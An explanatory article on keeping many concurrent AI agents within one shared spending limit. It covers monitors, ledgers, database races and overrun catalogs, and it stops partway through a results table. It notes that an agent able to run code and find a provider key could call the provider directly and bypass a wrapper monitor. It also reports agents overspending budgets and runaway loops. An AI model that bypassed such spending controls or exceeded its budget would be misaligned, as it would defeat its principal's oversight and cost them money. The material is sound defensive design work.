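# Enforcing a shared limit across many AI agents when none of them sees the total

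## What an aggregate limit is and why separate agents break it

An aggregate limit is a limit on the combined actions of all the agents acting for one principal, the person or organisation whose limit it is. Two people with separate debit cards on one joint account share an aggregate limit, as do trading desks that draw on the same firm's capital. Such a limit becomes hard to keep when the agents are AI systems that work at the same time and each has a record of its own purchases but can't see the total.

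### Agents, workflows and delegation

Here, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A program sends the model a task and a description of the tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the program stops the loop. Providers charge for every model call by the token, a short piece of text, and some tools cost much more. An effect is any change outside the agent that uses up budget, such as a payment, a paid call or an order.

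A workflow is a task divided among several agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a formal scheme for limiting what agents consume, describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator divides the task as it goes, delegates the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Workers can delegate in turn, and they can run in sequence or in parallel. So when the principal sets the limit, nobody may yet know how many agents will draw on it, or in what order.

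*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples of ordinary limits: a procurement agent that may spend $500, an incident-handling agent that may make 20 changes to live systems, and a research coordinator that may make 100 paid calls. When one program does all the work, it stores the remaining budget in its own memory. Once the coordinator creates workers and those workers create specialists, no single program stores the remaining budget unless someone has built one to do so.

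### Spending, exposure and rate

People use the word "limit" for three different quantities, and a method that keeps one within bounds may have no effect on the others.

Spending is cumulative, so used budget does not come back. If cᵢ(t) is the total amount agent i has been charged from the start until time t, then total spending is S(t) = c₁(t) + … + cₙ(t), and a spending limit B requires S(t) ≤ B.

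Exposure is what has been spent plus what could still be lost or charged through commitments already made. If S(t) is the amount spent by time t and mₖ is the most that open commitment k can cost, exposure is E(t) = S(t) + Σmₖ, summed over all commitments open at time t. Exposure can fall as well as rise. An agent that places an order for "up to $300" raises exposure by $300 before any money moves. If the seller then charges $240, exposure drops by $60, and if the seller cancels without a charge, it drops by the full $300. Zhu and Wang bound this same quantity, the settled charges plus the maximum charge of every operation whose outcome is uncertain. Exposure is never smaller than spending, so a system that holds exposure under the limit B also holds spending under B, provided that no commitment can cost more than its assumed maximum.

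A rate limit r caps the total used within a time window of length w. The amount used in the window ending at time t is S(t) − S(t − w), which must never exceed r. S can count orders instead of dollars. Capacity returns over time as old actions drop out of the window. A burst of tiny orders can break a rate limit on order count while spending almost nothing, and slow, steady spending can exhaust a spending limit without coming near a rate limit.

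Cloud providers have long enforced limits of this sort. Google Cloud's rate quotas limit usage per time period, while its allocation quotas limit how much of a resource a customer holds and its concurrent quotas limit how many operations run at once. All the applications in a project share its quotas, so these are aggregate limits.

For a spending limit the basic requirement fits on one line:

c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + cₙ(t) ≤ B, at every moment t.

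Ye and Tan call it a conservation law and require it to hold whether agents work in sequence, in parallel, in a hierarchy or in competition. It must hold at every moment. A team that reaches $1,200 at noon and gets $250 back in refunds by evening has still broken a limit of $1,000. Zhu and Wang therefore ask that the limit hold at each step of a run, counting operations still in progress. The limit must also be hard, meaning that it stops further spending. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, contrasts a cap that cuts off a service with one that sends a warning email, which the owner may not read until the next morning. Amazon's cloud division and Google Cloud both introduced hard monthly caps in 2026, but such a cap covers only what one provider bills, so agents that buy from many sellers need the total tracked elsewhere.

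### Five purchasing agents and $1,000

A company is fitting out a small office and gives the job to five purchasing agents: one for furniture, one for screens, one for software, one for stationery and one for kitchen supplies. They share a limit of $1,000. Each can pay from the company's account but records only its own orders.

The simplest safeguard is to give every agent the full limit as a personal cap. Before a purchase of x dollars, agent i checks that cᵢ + x ≤ 1,000, where cᵢ is the amount it has already spent. Suppose the five agents spend $350, $280, $310, $190 and $260. Every check passes, but the total is $1,390, which exceeds the limit by $390. This excess is called the overshoot. The checks would also let each agent spend $1,000, for a total of $5,000. In general, personal caps of B dollars allow n agents to spend nB, and n is not fixed if agents can create more agents.

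In Docker's agent software, agents that name the same budget draw on one shared pot. Docker's documentation page *Budget* explains that if each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its spending ceiling by creating more sub-agents. A contributor to *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a discussion on the forum of the agent framework CrewAI, tested both arrangements with a budget of 500 units. Two processes that each kept a local counter spent 1,000 units in total, but when both reserved from one shared record, the same loop stopped at exactly 500. The test was informal and the contributor sells a tool in this area, but the result is what arithmetic predicts, since with local counters each process could spend the full 500.

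Telling the agents about the shared limit isn't enough to enforce it. Suppose every prompt contains the sentence "You and four colleagues share $1,000", and the furniture agent is about to order a desk for $300. The order respects the limit if the other four have spent nothing, but breaks it if they have spent $900. The model receives the same instruction, search results, and list of its own orders in both cases, so it is equally likely to buy the desk in either. With only that information, an agent could be sure of respecting the limit only by assuming that its colleagues had already spent the full $1,000, and if all five assumed this, nobody would buy anything. The company can avoid this problem by fixing in advance how much each agent may spend, but that replaces the shared limit with five small ones.

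Agents could report their purchases to one another, which would help but would not be enough, because models don't always stay within a budget even when they can see it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, broke its budget in 32.8% of tasks despite explicit cost feedback in the prompt. Using a stronger agent does not reliably fix this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its remaining budget. The agents were consistently over-optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed.

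Training helps agents keep to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of episodes before training, and budget-aware rewards raised compliance. But the trained agents could see the total and remaining budget as they worked. Training can teach a model to use that information but can't supply it. Ye and Tan therefore class budget prompts as soft enforcement and assign hard enforcement to an external monitor, a program that halts the agent regardless of the model's output.

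### A catalog of 63 overruns

An aggregate limit fails when every agent stays within a sensible cap of its own and the total still goes over. Not all budget overruns are of this kind. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record and ran up about $50,000 in under an hour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports $1,000 in wasted tokens over a weekend. Each case involved one agent, and an ordinary cap on that agent would have ended it. Individual caps can also stop some overruns that involve several agents. Ye and Tan describe a system of four agents with no budget limits, where two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and produced a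 bill of $47,000. A modest cap on either of the two would have broken the loop. Microsoft's post on its cost-control system TokenOps describes a pattern similar to an aggregate failure within a single run, in which a few hundred model calls together overspend although no single call looks wrong.

Zhu and Wang cite the largest collection of cases, a 2026 catalog of 63 confirmed overruns in production. The catalog's author started with GitHub projects that had tags such as "ai-agent" and at least 1,000 stars, then kept the 21 frameworks that either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway cost. The author searched their issue trackers for words like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Each entry needed a stated loss in dollars or tokens, a specific mechanism, or an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. The 110 entries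 consist of the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers admitted, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

The author also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that operators could not see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context (ever more text re-sent with each call) | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
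| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Delegation accounts for 11 of the 110 entries, or a tenth. That share is of all entries, not of the 63 confirmed overruns. The most common mechanism is the retry loop, which can occur with only one agent.

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, judged whether each entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's statement. Agreement on these labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the eight mechanisms, kappa was only 0.44. Some of the disagreement was over whether an entry showed a retry loop or delegation to several agents, so the count of eleven is approximate.

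The catalog cannot show how common overruns are, and its author does not claim that it does. The author chose projects partly because their public records contained budget trouble, then searched those records for more. Because this selection favors projects with failures, the number of failures found cannot be used to estimate a rate. As a check, the same author took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for failures and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. A single rater did the coding, and 12 in 20 is the share of projects with at least one report, not the share of runs that overspend.

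*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which 21% of enterprises could not halt such spending in real time. This figure does not measure how often they needed to do so.

### What stands in the way of a shared ledger

The obvious remedy for the five purchasing agents is a single authoritative ledger of how much they have spent, how much they have reserved and how much remains, together with a program that refuses any payment larger than the remaining balance. Most of the methods that work either build on this idea or find a way to do without a single ledger. Four difficulties complicate using one.

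One problem is timing. If the ledger shows $300 left, the furniture agent and the screen agent can both read it, both conclude that they can spend $250, and both buy, bringing the total to $1,200. In a test by the catalog's author, three agents that shared an unguarded counter overspent in all 30 trials. A balance can also be out of date before an agent reads it. Microsoft points out that conventional cost tools usually work from billing data and are not in the request path, so an agent caught in a loop can keep spending before the next update.

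The kitchen agent may also lose contact with the ledger. It can then stop, perhaps with plenty of money left, or carry on from the last balance it saw. If two agents are cut off from each other and both last saw a balance of $200, each can spend that same $200.

Even a ledger that agents can reach needs correct entries. If the software agent sends a $200 payment and gets no reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. A ledger that releases the $200 too soon will let another agent spend it again. The cost of an action can also be uncertain. Ye and Tan note that a model call's token use is known only when the call ends, so a call that seemed to fit under the limit can push the total past it.

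The last difficulty is deliberate splitting, in which an agent divides one large action into smaller ones so that each passes a check the whole would fail. Suppose the company wants a human to approve any order above $400. An agent that needs a $900 conference table from a seller who takes instalments can place three $300 orders, or place one and have two other agents place one each. Checking each order separately misses the split in both cases, and checking each agent's total misses it when the orders are spread across agents. Only a rule that adds the three payments together, whichever agents send them, will detect both.

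## Limits as properties of a whole history of actions

As the example of the $300 desk showed, no program can apply a rule about totals by looking at one payment. The limit is a property of the five agents' whole history of purchases. Computer scientists developed a vocabulary for such properties to reason about programs that run at the same time. One can use it to work out which limits a program can enforce, which it can only report on, and where the enforcing program has to be placed.

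### Traces and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of events that a system produces as it runs. In the office job, each event can be a payment, with its agent and amount, so a trace might begin (furniture, $350), (screens, $280), (software, $310). A prefix is the beginning of a trace, such as the first two of these payments. A property is the set of all traces that meet some requirement.

The standard definition of a safety property comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P:

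if σ ∉ P, then for some i and for every continuation τ, the first i events of σ followed by τ ∉ P.

A violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. Alpern and Schneider work with infinite sequences and treat a run that ends as repeating its final state forever.

A spending cap of B fits this definition. Let the k-th payment be xₖ ≥ 0 and let Sₖ = x₁ + … + xₖ. The cap requires Sₖ ≤ B for every k. If a trace breaks the cap, there is a first k with Sₖ > B. Every trace that begins with the same k payments has the same Sₖ, so it breaks the cap too. Those k payments are the prefix that the definition requires.

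The proof never uses the assumption that payments are non-negative, so a cap on the running total is a safety property with or without refunds. The assumption matters only if the company caps the final total instead. Without refunds, the total never falls, so a run that exceeds $1,000 at any point also ends above $1,000, and the two caps are equivalent. With refunds, the team that reached $1,200 and got $250 back broke the running cap but satisfies the final one. Because a large enough refund can repair any excess, the cap on the final total is then not a safety property. The proof also covers limits on exposure and rate, because it works for any quantity computable from the events up to a given moment.

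### Requirements that later events can repair

Suppose a supplier gives a discount to customers who spend at least $600, and the company tells its agents to reach that amount. No prefix permanently breaks this requirement, because agents that have spent only $200 can still spend another $400. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If the company wants its agents to spend at least $600 and never more than $1,000, the cap is the safety part and the minimum is the liveness part.

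Adding a deadline to a spending minimum makes it a safety property. For example, if the requirement is "at least $600 by Friday" and only $540 has been spent when Friday ends, no later purchase can meet the requirement.

A limit on an average is harder to classify. Say the company wants the average order to cost at most $100 when the job ends. The furniture agent starts with a $300 desk, so the average is $300. After three more orders of $20 each, the average is $360 / 4 = $90, and the run complies. The company could require an average of at most $100 after every order, which would be a safety property, but that would rule out every run that starts with the desk, including the one that ends at $90. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes this trade-off in general terms. A program that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but it rules out some runs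 that the looser rule allows.

Some repairable requirements become impossible to meet long before the end. If the agents may place only five orders and the first costs $600, the average cannot fall below $120 even if the other four are free, so any lower limit on the average can no longer be met. Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, study programs that consider every possible continuation and report a permanent violation as soon as no continuation can succeed. In their example, a buyer agent bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket it has found so far and must finally settle on one particular ticket, priced at 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks anything cheaper, the requirement has failed for good, though a check of past events alone would not reveal this until the end. The general problem is undecidable even with simple arithmetic,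 so they identify restricted classes of rules for which a program can solve it. A plain spending cap can be checked from the current total alone, because agents that are still under the limit can always comply by buying nothing more.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor, the external program that watches the agents, can enforce only safety properties if it must decide from the events so far and its one possible response is to halt the run. Such a monitor cannot determine whether a repair will come, and the run might stop at any point, so it must reject any prefix that breaks the rule as it stands. It therefore also rejects every run in which the repair would have followed.

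Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the events it accepts and the state each one leads to. If the next event is not on the list, the monitor halts the run. For the office limit the state is a single number:

- Start with s = 0.
- When agent i requests a payment of x dollars and s + x ≤ 1,000, accept it and replace s with s + x.
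- When s + x > 1,000, halt the run.

The rule ignores i because it doesn't matter which agent pays. Payments of $350, $280 and $310 bring s to $940. If the stationery agent then requests $190, the automaton halts the run and the total stays at $940. Schneider points out that a rule about past sums can require storage that grows without bound. A cap avoids this because s never exceeds the limit, so s has only 100,001 possible values when counted in cents.

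Halting everything would also block the kitchen agent's $45 tea order, which fits within the limit. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyzes edit automata, which can also suppress or insert events. An edit automaton can suppress the $190 order, let the agents carry on and later accept the tea, for a total of $985. Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is not enough, because a monitor that refused every purchase would keep the office under $1,000 but would be useless.

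Edit automata can enforce every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. They could enforce the limit on the average at the end of the job by withholding the order for the $300 desk until the agents had asked for three $20 items, then releasing all four orders. This works in the mathematical model because the agents keep making requests while the desk order waits. A real furniture agent might need the desk's delivery date before it could choose anything else, so it would never place the cheap orders. Enforcing a cap only requires refusing an order and returning an error message.

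Both kinds of monitor can enforce a rule only if they can stop the event that would break it, and they can't stop some events. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This rule is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because none can stop time from passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

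*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this condition by distinguishing controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at a controllable event. The monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or the passage of time. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because the violation happens at a clock tick.

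The minimum of $600 by Friday is unenforceable for the same reason. A limit on spending over the past 30 days can be enforced, because the total rises only when somebody pays and falls as old payments leave the window. But the monitor can enforce a cap only if every charge needs its approval first. Suppose the office has spent $940 when a software subscription renews for $100 on the vendor's schedule. The monitor can record the renewal but cannot refuse it, and the total reaches $1,040. To prevent this, the monitor has to limit exposure instead of settled spending, so that it counts the renewal when the software agent signs up and can still refuse it.

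### Writing the limit as a formula

A lifetime cap needs one variable, but rules with time windows and separate totals for different customers or kinds of purchase quickly become awkward to write as automata. Metric first-order temporal logic is a language for such rules. Its formulas can refer to the data in events, such as names and amounts, and to how long ago each event happened. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) adds sums, counts and averages modeled on those in database queries. Its opening example is a fraud rule that forbids any user from withdrawing more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days.

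Suppose the company's limit were $1,000 in any 30 days. In their notation, slightly adapted, it reads:

□ ∀s. [SUMₐ i, p, a. ◆[0,30) pay(i, p, a)](s) → s ≤ 1000

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The expression pay(i, p, a) holds when agent i makes payment number p, for the amount a. The operator ◆[0,30) picks out the payments made less than 30 days ago. SUM adds their amounts and stores the result in s. The symbols □ and ∀s require that s be at most 1,000 at every point in the log.

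Here is the formula applied to a short log. The monitor tests each payment before it goes out, and refused payments do not enter the log.

| Day | Proposed payment | Earlier payments in the window | Sum with the new one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furniture, $350 | none | $350 | Allow |
| 9 | Screens, $280 | $350 | $630 | Allow |
| 20 | Software, $310 | $350, $280 | $940 | Allow |
| 28 | Stationery, $190 | $350, $280, $310 | $1,130 | Refuse |
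| 31 | Stationery, $190 | $280, $310 | $780 | Allow |
| 36 | Kitchen, $260 | $280, $310, $190 | $1,040 | Refuse |
| 39 | Kitchen, $260 | $310, $190 | $760 | Allow |

On day 31 the furniture payment is exactly 30 days old and drops out of the window, which makes room for the stationery. All five orders eventually go through, for a total of $1,390. That is more than a lifetime cap of $1,000 would allow, but no 30-day window contains more than $940.

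The payment number p is necessary because the logic works with sets, in which identical entries count only once. Basin and colleagues give an example log in which Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at one time and another 3 later. The simple formula yields 12 instead of 15 because it counts the two withdrawals of 3 as one. Adding the time to each entry corrects the sum, but if two identical withdrawals can happen at the same time, the entries need something more, such as p, to tell them apart. This kind of error always makes the total too low, so a spending limit that relies on it can allow overspending.

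The window also takes more memory, because the monitor has to store each payment until it is 30 days old, whereas a lifetime cap needs only the running total. Token buckets, a common way to limit rates, need less storage but enforce a somewhat different rule. In tests on fraud rules, the prototype by Basin and colleagues ran faster than the PostgreSQL database and slower than STREAM, a tool built for data streams, though within the same order of magnitude. A later project, *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020), supplies a machine-checked proof that a monitor for an extended version of the logic, including counts and sums, gives correct answers.

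*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies metric first-order temporal logic to AI agents. The system intercepts each message or tool call before it takes effect and translates it into a logical event. It adds the event to a copy of the history, then uses MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, to check whether the extended history breaks a rule. If it does, the system can block the action, mask part of the data or issue a warning. Otherwise the action goes ahead and enters the real history. The tests covered hospital outreach, supply-chain planning and travel booking, with 20 tasks each, and used agents running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The success rate of attacks fell to 0%, and the checks added 4.87% to running time on average.

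The rules in *Maris* protect privacy. One forbids messages to patients unless an agent has queried the patient database within the past hour. The tests show that agents can work under such history-based rules with little delay, but not how well the method handles a shared total. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate two of the rules from plain English into formulas, ten times each. All 20 formulas caught the violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing a pair of quotation marks.

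### Late and missing events

So far we have assumed that the monitor receives every event in order. If agents report their payments over a network, some reports will arrive late or not at all. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) designed a monitor for these conditions in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*. Its verdicts are true, false and unknown, and they proved that a true or false verdict never changes when missing reports arrive. One of their example rules bars a customer who makes a transaction of $2,000 or more from making another within three days. Without information about the second day, the monitor cannot yet confirm that the customer complied, but a report of another transaction on the first day is enough to declare a violation. Their prototype handled hundreds of events per second with messages out of order.

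Their logic has no operator for sums, but the same reasoning applies to the office limit. Suppose the monitor has reports of $350 and $280, and gaps in the sequence numbers show that two more are missing. If there are no refunds, the total is at least $630. It could be $650 or $1,400, so the verdict is unknown. If the reports it had totaled $1,050, the violation would be certain. An incomplete log can therefore prove that the agents exceeded the cap but not that they stayed within it.

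*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm, written for privacy law, that checks as much of a rule as the current log permits and returns the rest as a smaller rule to check later. For the office, that smaller rule would be that the two missing payments total at most $370. This is more useful than "unknown" to an auditor who can wait for the reports, but a monitor that must answer the kitchen agent now has to refuse or assume some maximum for the missing payments. The difficulty is much smaller if agents ask for permission before they pay, because the monitor can then record each payment as it approves it, without depending on later reports to show that the payment exists.

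### Why local rules do not add up to the shared limit

Giving each agent its own monitor is poorly suited to the office limit, because the payments that count toward it happen at all five agents. Schneider showed that several monitors running side by side enforce the conjunction of their rules, so a run passes if it satisfies every rule. For distributed systems he suggested a separate automaton for each machine, which works well when all the events that matter to a rule happen on one machine.

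Suppose each monitor receives only its own agent's payments. In one run, only the furniture agent spends money, and it spends $600. In another, only the screen agent spends money, also $600. Both runs respect the limit, so the monitors should allow them. If both agents spend $600 in the same run, each monitor receives exactly the events it received when its agent spent alone, so it allows them again, and the $1,200 total exceeds the limit. Monitors that do not communicate must therefore either let some overspending through or forbid some runs that the limit allows. Fixed caps on each agent prevent overspending by forbidding some allowed runs, and isolated agents cannot safely share unallocated money.

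In the temporal logic, ending the SUM expression with (s; i) instead of (s) computes a separate total for each agent. The orders that came to $1,390 then produce five totals, all well below $1,000, so the rule reports no violation.

### The monitor on the only path

A monitor that adds up everyone's payments can't enforce a shared limit if an agent can pay without going through it. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, credits Anderson with the concept of a reference monitor in 1972. A reference monitor gets control at every event relevant to the rule, blocks any event that would break it, and is protected against tampering. The first condition is complete mediation, which means that no effect can occur without passing through the monitor.

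Complete mediation takes a lot of work. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. A purchasing agent might pay through the company's payment service, use a card saved in a browser, or email a seller to accept a quote and ask for an invoice. The company can block the first two routes by giving the payment credentials only to the monitor. Email is harder to control because an accepted quote can bind the company before any money moves, so outgoing mail to sellers also has to pass through the monitor.

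The monitor must also be isolated, so that agents cannot change its rules or running total. Isolation depends partly on where the monitor runs. Microsoft's TokenOps places a thin wrapper around the program that calls the model, inside the agent's own software. The wrapper is simple to install and covers every call that goes through it. But an agent that can run its own code and find the provider's access key can call the provider directly. *Maris* is also part of the agent framework, and its security analysis assumes that an attacker doesn't control the host computer's operating system.

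The AWS guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop. The checks run at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through, so a manipulated prompt cannot make the agent bypass its limits. They run before each call instead of triggering an alert afterwards. This is stronger than a wrapper, provided the agents have no credentials that work without the gateway.

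A well-placed gateway can still total the wrong set of calls. A per-request limit checks each call without counting earlier ones in the trace. AWS recommends limits per cycle of an agent's loop, to catch a single runaway loop; per task, to cover all the work inside one user request; and per day. Microsoft argues that most gateways keep budgets by access key, user or team, whereas agents spend money by the run, which includes everything from a task's first model call to its last, including calls by sub-agents. In its comparison, LiteLLM budgets by project or user, Portkey by key, workspace or provider, and Cloudflare's gateway by categories such as user, team and application.

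That comparison comes from the maker of a competing tool, and the contrast may be less sharp than it suggests. Microsoft itself notes that a LiteLLM team budget can cap a whole multi-step loop if all the calls use the team's key, and its reference list includes LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions. What matters for the office is which payments the gateway adds together:

| Limit set per | Payments that share one total | How the five agents could still exceed $1,000 |
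|---|---|---|
| Request | None | Five separate orders of $278 |
| Access key | All payments made with that key | Agents with different keys |
| Run | All payments that carry the same run identifier | Two runs started for the same job |
| Principal | All payments for the company | Payments that bypass the gateway |

Even a per-run limit fails if each process keeps its own counter, as in the CrewAI forum test. Microsoft found the same fault in TokenOps after it had passed all its tests, and fixed it by moving the counter into a shared ledger. By default, though, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared one after the call, because a strict check requires a trip across the network every time.

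## Races and out-of-date balances

The monitor for the office limit kept one running total and handled requests one at a time. When five agents work at once, several may act on the same balance before any of them changes it, which is called a race. The balance may also be out of date, because charges take minutes or hours to reach it. A lock can prevent races, but the balance will still be missing any charges that haven't arrived.

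### Five agents read the same balance

Suppose a shared ledger shows $1,000 left and each agent wants to place an order for $400. An agent reads the balance, compares it with the price, pays the seller and records the payment. When the agents run side by side, the steps can fall in this order:

1. All five agents read the ledger and get $1,000.
2. Each agent finds that $400 is less than $1,000 and approves its own order.
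3. Each agent pays. The company has now spent $2,000.
4. Each agent records its $400.

Every check was correct when the agent made it, but the balance can change before the agent pays. Programmers call this a check-then-act race. The balance the ledger shows afterwards depends on how the agents record their spending. If each one subtracts $400 from the $1,000 it read earlier and writes down the result, all five write $600, and the next agent can spend another $600. If the ledger itself subtracts $400 five times, it ends at −$1,000, which is accurate, but the agents have already overspent.

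In general, let R be the remaining budget and let m agents each request an amount c. If c ≤ R and all of them read the balance before any records a payment, all m requests pass, and

overshoot = max(0, mc − R).

The overshoot here is 5 × $400 − $1,000 = $1,000. It is largest when each agent asks for everything that is left (c = R), which gives an overshoot of (m − 1)R. Five orders of $1,000 would exceed the limit by $4,000, so the shared balance would protect the company no better than a separate $1,000 cap for each agent.

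A race can happen whenever a second agent reads the balance after the first has read it but before the first has recorded its payment, even if their requests arrive at different times. In ordinary software that gap may last a few microseconds, but an agent that waits for a model's answer or a seller's checkout page before recording its payment can leave the gap open for seconds or minutes, which makes a race far more likely.

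### Why a database transaction may not be enough

An engineer might put the check and the record inside a database transaction, a group of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. This prevents the race only if the database separates simultaneous transactions strictly enough.

Many databases offer snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. When a transaction tries to commit, or make its changes permanent, the database checks whether another transaction has written to any of the same rows in the meantime. If so, only one of them can commit. This works if the whole budget is stored in one row. All five agents try to change that row, one succeeds, and the others have to start again and read the updated balance of $600.

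It fails when the agents write to different rows. Suppose the company keeps the $1,000 in two accounts, furniture and screens, with $500 in each. Either account may go below zero as long as their combined balance does not.

| Step | Furniture agent | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read both accounts | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 |
| Check a $600 order | $400 would remain, so approve | $400 would remain, so approve |
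| Write to its own account | Furniture becomes −$100 | Screens becomes −$100 |
| Commit | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The combined balance is now −$200. The two agents changed different rows, so the database finds no conflict, although each agent's decision depended on a number that the other was changing. This error is called write skew. A ledger that stores every purchase as a new row has the same weakness, because two transactions that add different rows do not conflict.

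Serializable execution rules this out by requiring a result that the transactions could also have produced by running one after another in some order. Whichever agent goes first, the other finds $400 left and refuses its own order. A database can enforce this by locking the data that a transaction reads as well as the data it writes, or by tracking reads and canceling a transaction when the combination of reads and writes might break this guarantee. PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read setting gives snapshot isolation, and its Serializable setting adds the tracking of reads.

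Even serializable execution covers only the data inside the database. If the screen agent pays the seller during a transaction that the database then cancels, the money has still gone out, but the database has no record of it. The agent therefore has to commit a reservation, an amount set aside for a payment that has not yet gone out, before it pays.

### One ledger that checks and reserves

The standard repair is a central ledger, in which the amounts spent, reserved and left always add up to the limit. It supports two operations:

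- **Reserve x.** If x is no more than the amount left, move x from "left" to "reserved" and approve. Otherwise refuse.
- **Settle x at actual charge a.** Remove x from "reserved", add a to "spent" and return x − a to "left".

Each operation must be atomic, which means that no other request can run between its comparison and its change to the numbers. The five orders for $400 now go differently:

| Request, in order of arrival | Left before | Answer | Left after |
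|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, $400 | $1,000 | Approve | $600 |
| Screens, $400 | $600 | Approve | $200 |
| Software, $400 | $200 | Refuse | $200 |
| Stationery, $400 | $200 | Refuse | $200 |
| Kitchen, $400 | $200 | Refuse | $200 |

The company spends at most $800. If the furniture seller charges only $370, settlement returns $30 and the amount left rises to $230.

This holds for any number of agents because the sum of "spent" and "reserved" can rise only when the ledger approves a reservation, and the ledger approves one only if the new sum stays within the limit. Settlement can't raise the sum as long as the charge is no larger than the reservation. The ledger therefore keeps both spending and exposure within the limit, provided that every payment goes through it and no reservation is smaller than its charge.

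The ledger approves requests in the order they arrive, regardless of importance. If the office cannot open without the software, the company has stayed within its limit but bought less important items instead.

In a relational database, a single conditional statement can check the balance and subtract from it, for example by reducing the balance by 400 only where it is at least 400. The agent proceeds only if the statement changed a row. Inside a single program, a lock around the reserve operation has the same effect. The program should hold the lock only for the arithmetic. Holding it until the seller confirms would also prevent overspending, but the agents would have to shop one at a time.

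Agents can overspend a shared budget when the balance check is separate from the update, even if the update is atomic, meaning it runs as one indivisible step. Pydantic's *Spend* describes a budget feature for a Python agent library that can keep its counters in Redis, a fast shared database. An atomic script adds the cost of each model response to every budget it counts against. But the library checks the balance before the model call and adds the cost afterward, so several runs can pass the check before any of them records a charge. Pydantic promises only that no request starts once the budget is exhausted, and recommends the feature for limiting runaway loops rather than as an accounting ledger.

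The single script does keep totals consistent when a purchase counts against more than one budget. A purchase may count against both a daily and a monthly budget, and a failure between two separate updates would leave it in one total and missing from the other. A ledger that reserves money also has to check and reserve against all overlapping limits in one step. Otherwise, a request that passes the daily limit but fails the monthly one will leave money set aside for an order that never goes out.

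### An experiment with three child agents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which also contains the catalog of 63 overruns, reports the test in which the unguarded counter overspent in all 30 trials. The counter was one of five conditions. In each trial, a parent program started three child agents at once, and each child tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Khan measured costs in small units. In the first four conditions, a call actually cost 23 units, and the programs that reserved money in advance set aside 31 per call.

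The racy Python version checked the shared budget before the call and recorded the units used afterward. While the first child waited for the model, the other two checked the same unchanged budget. The locked Python version reserved 31 units under a lock, made the call, and then returned the unused units.

Two other versions used Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In the first, Khan defined a budget as a value that the program cannot copy. The parent has to split it into three parts and give one to each child. Once a child has its part, neither the parent nor a sibling can spend it. The last version went back to a single shared budget with a lock.

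| Version | Limit | Trials over the limit | Average spending | Children allowed to call |
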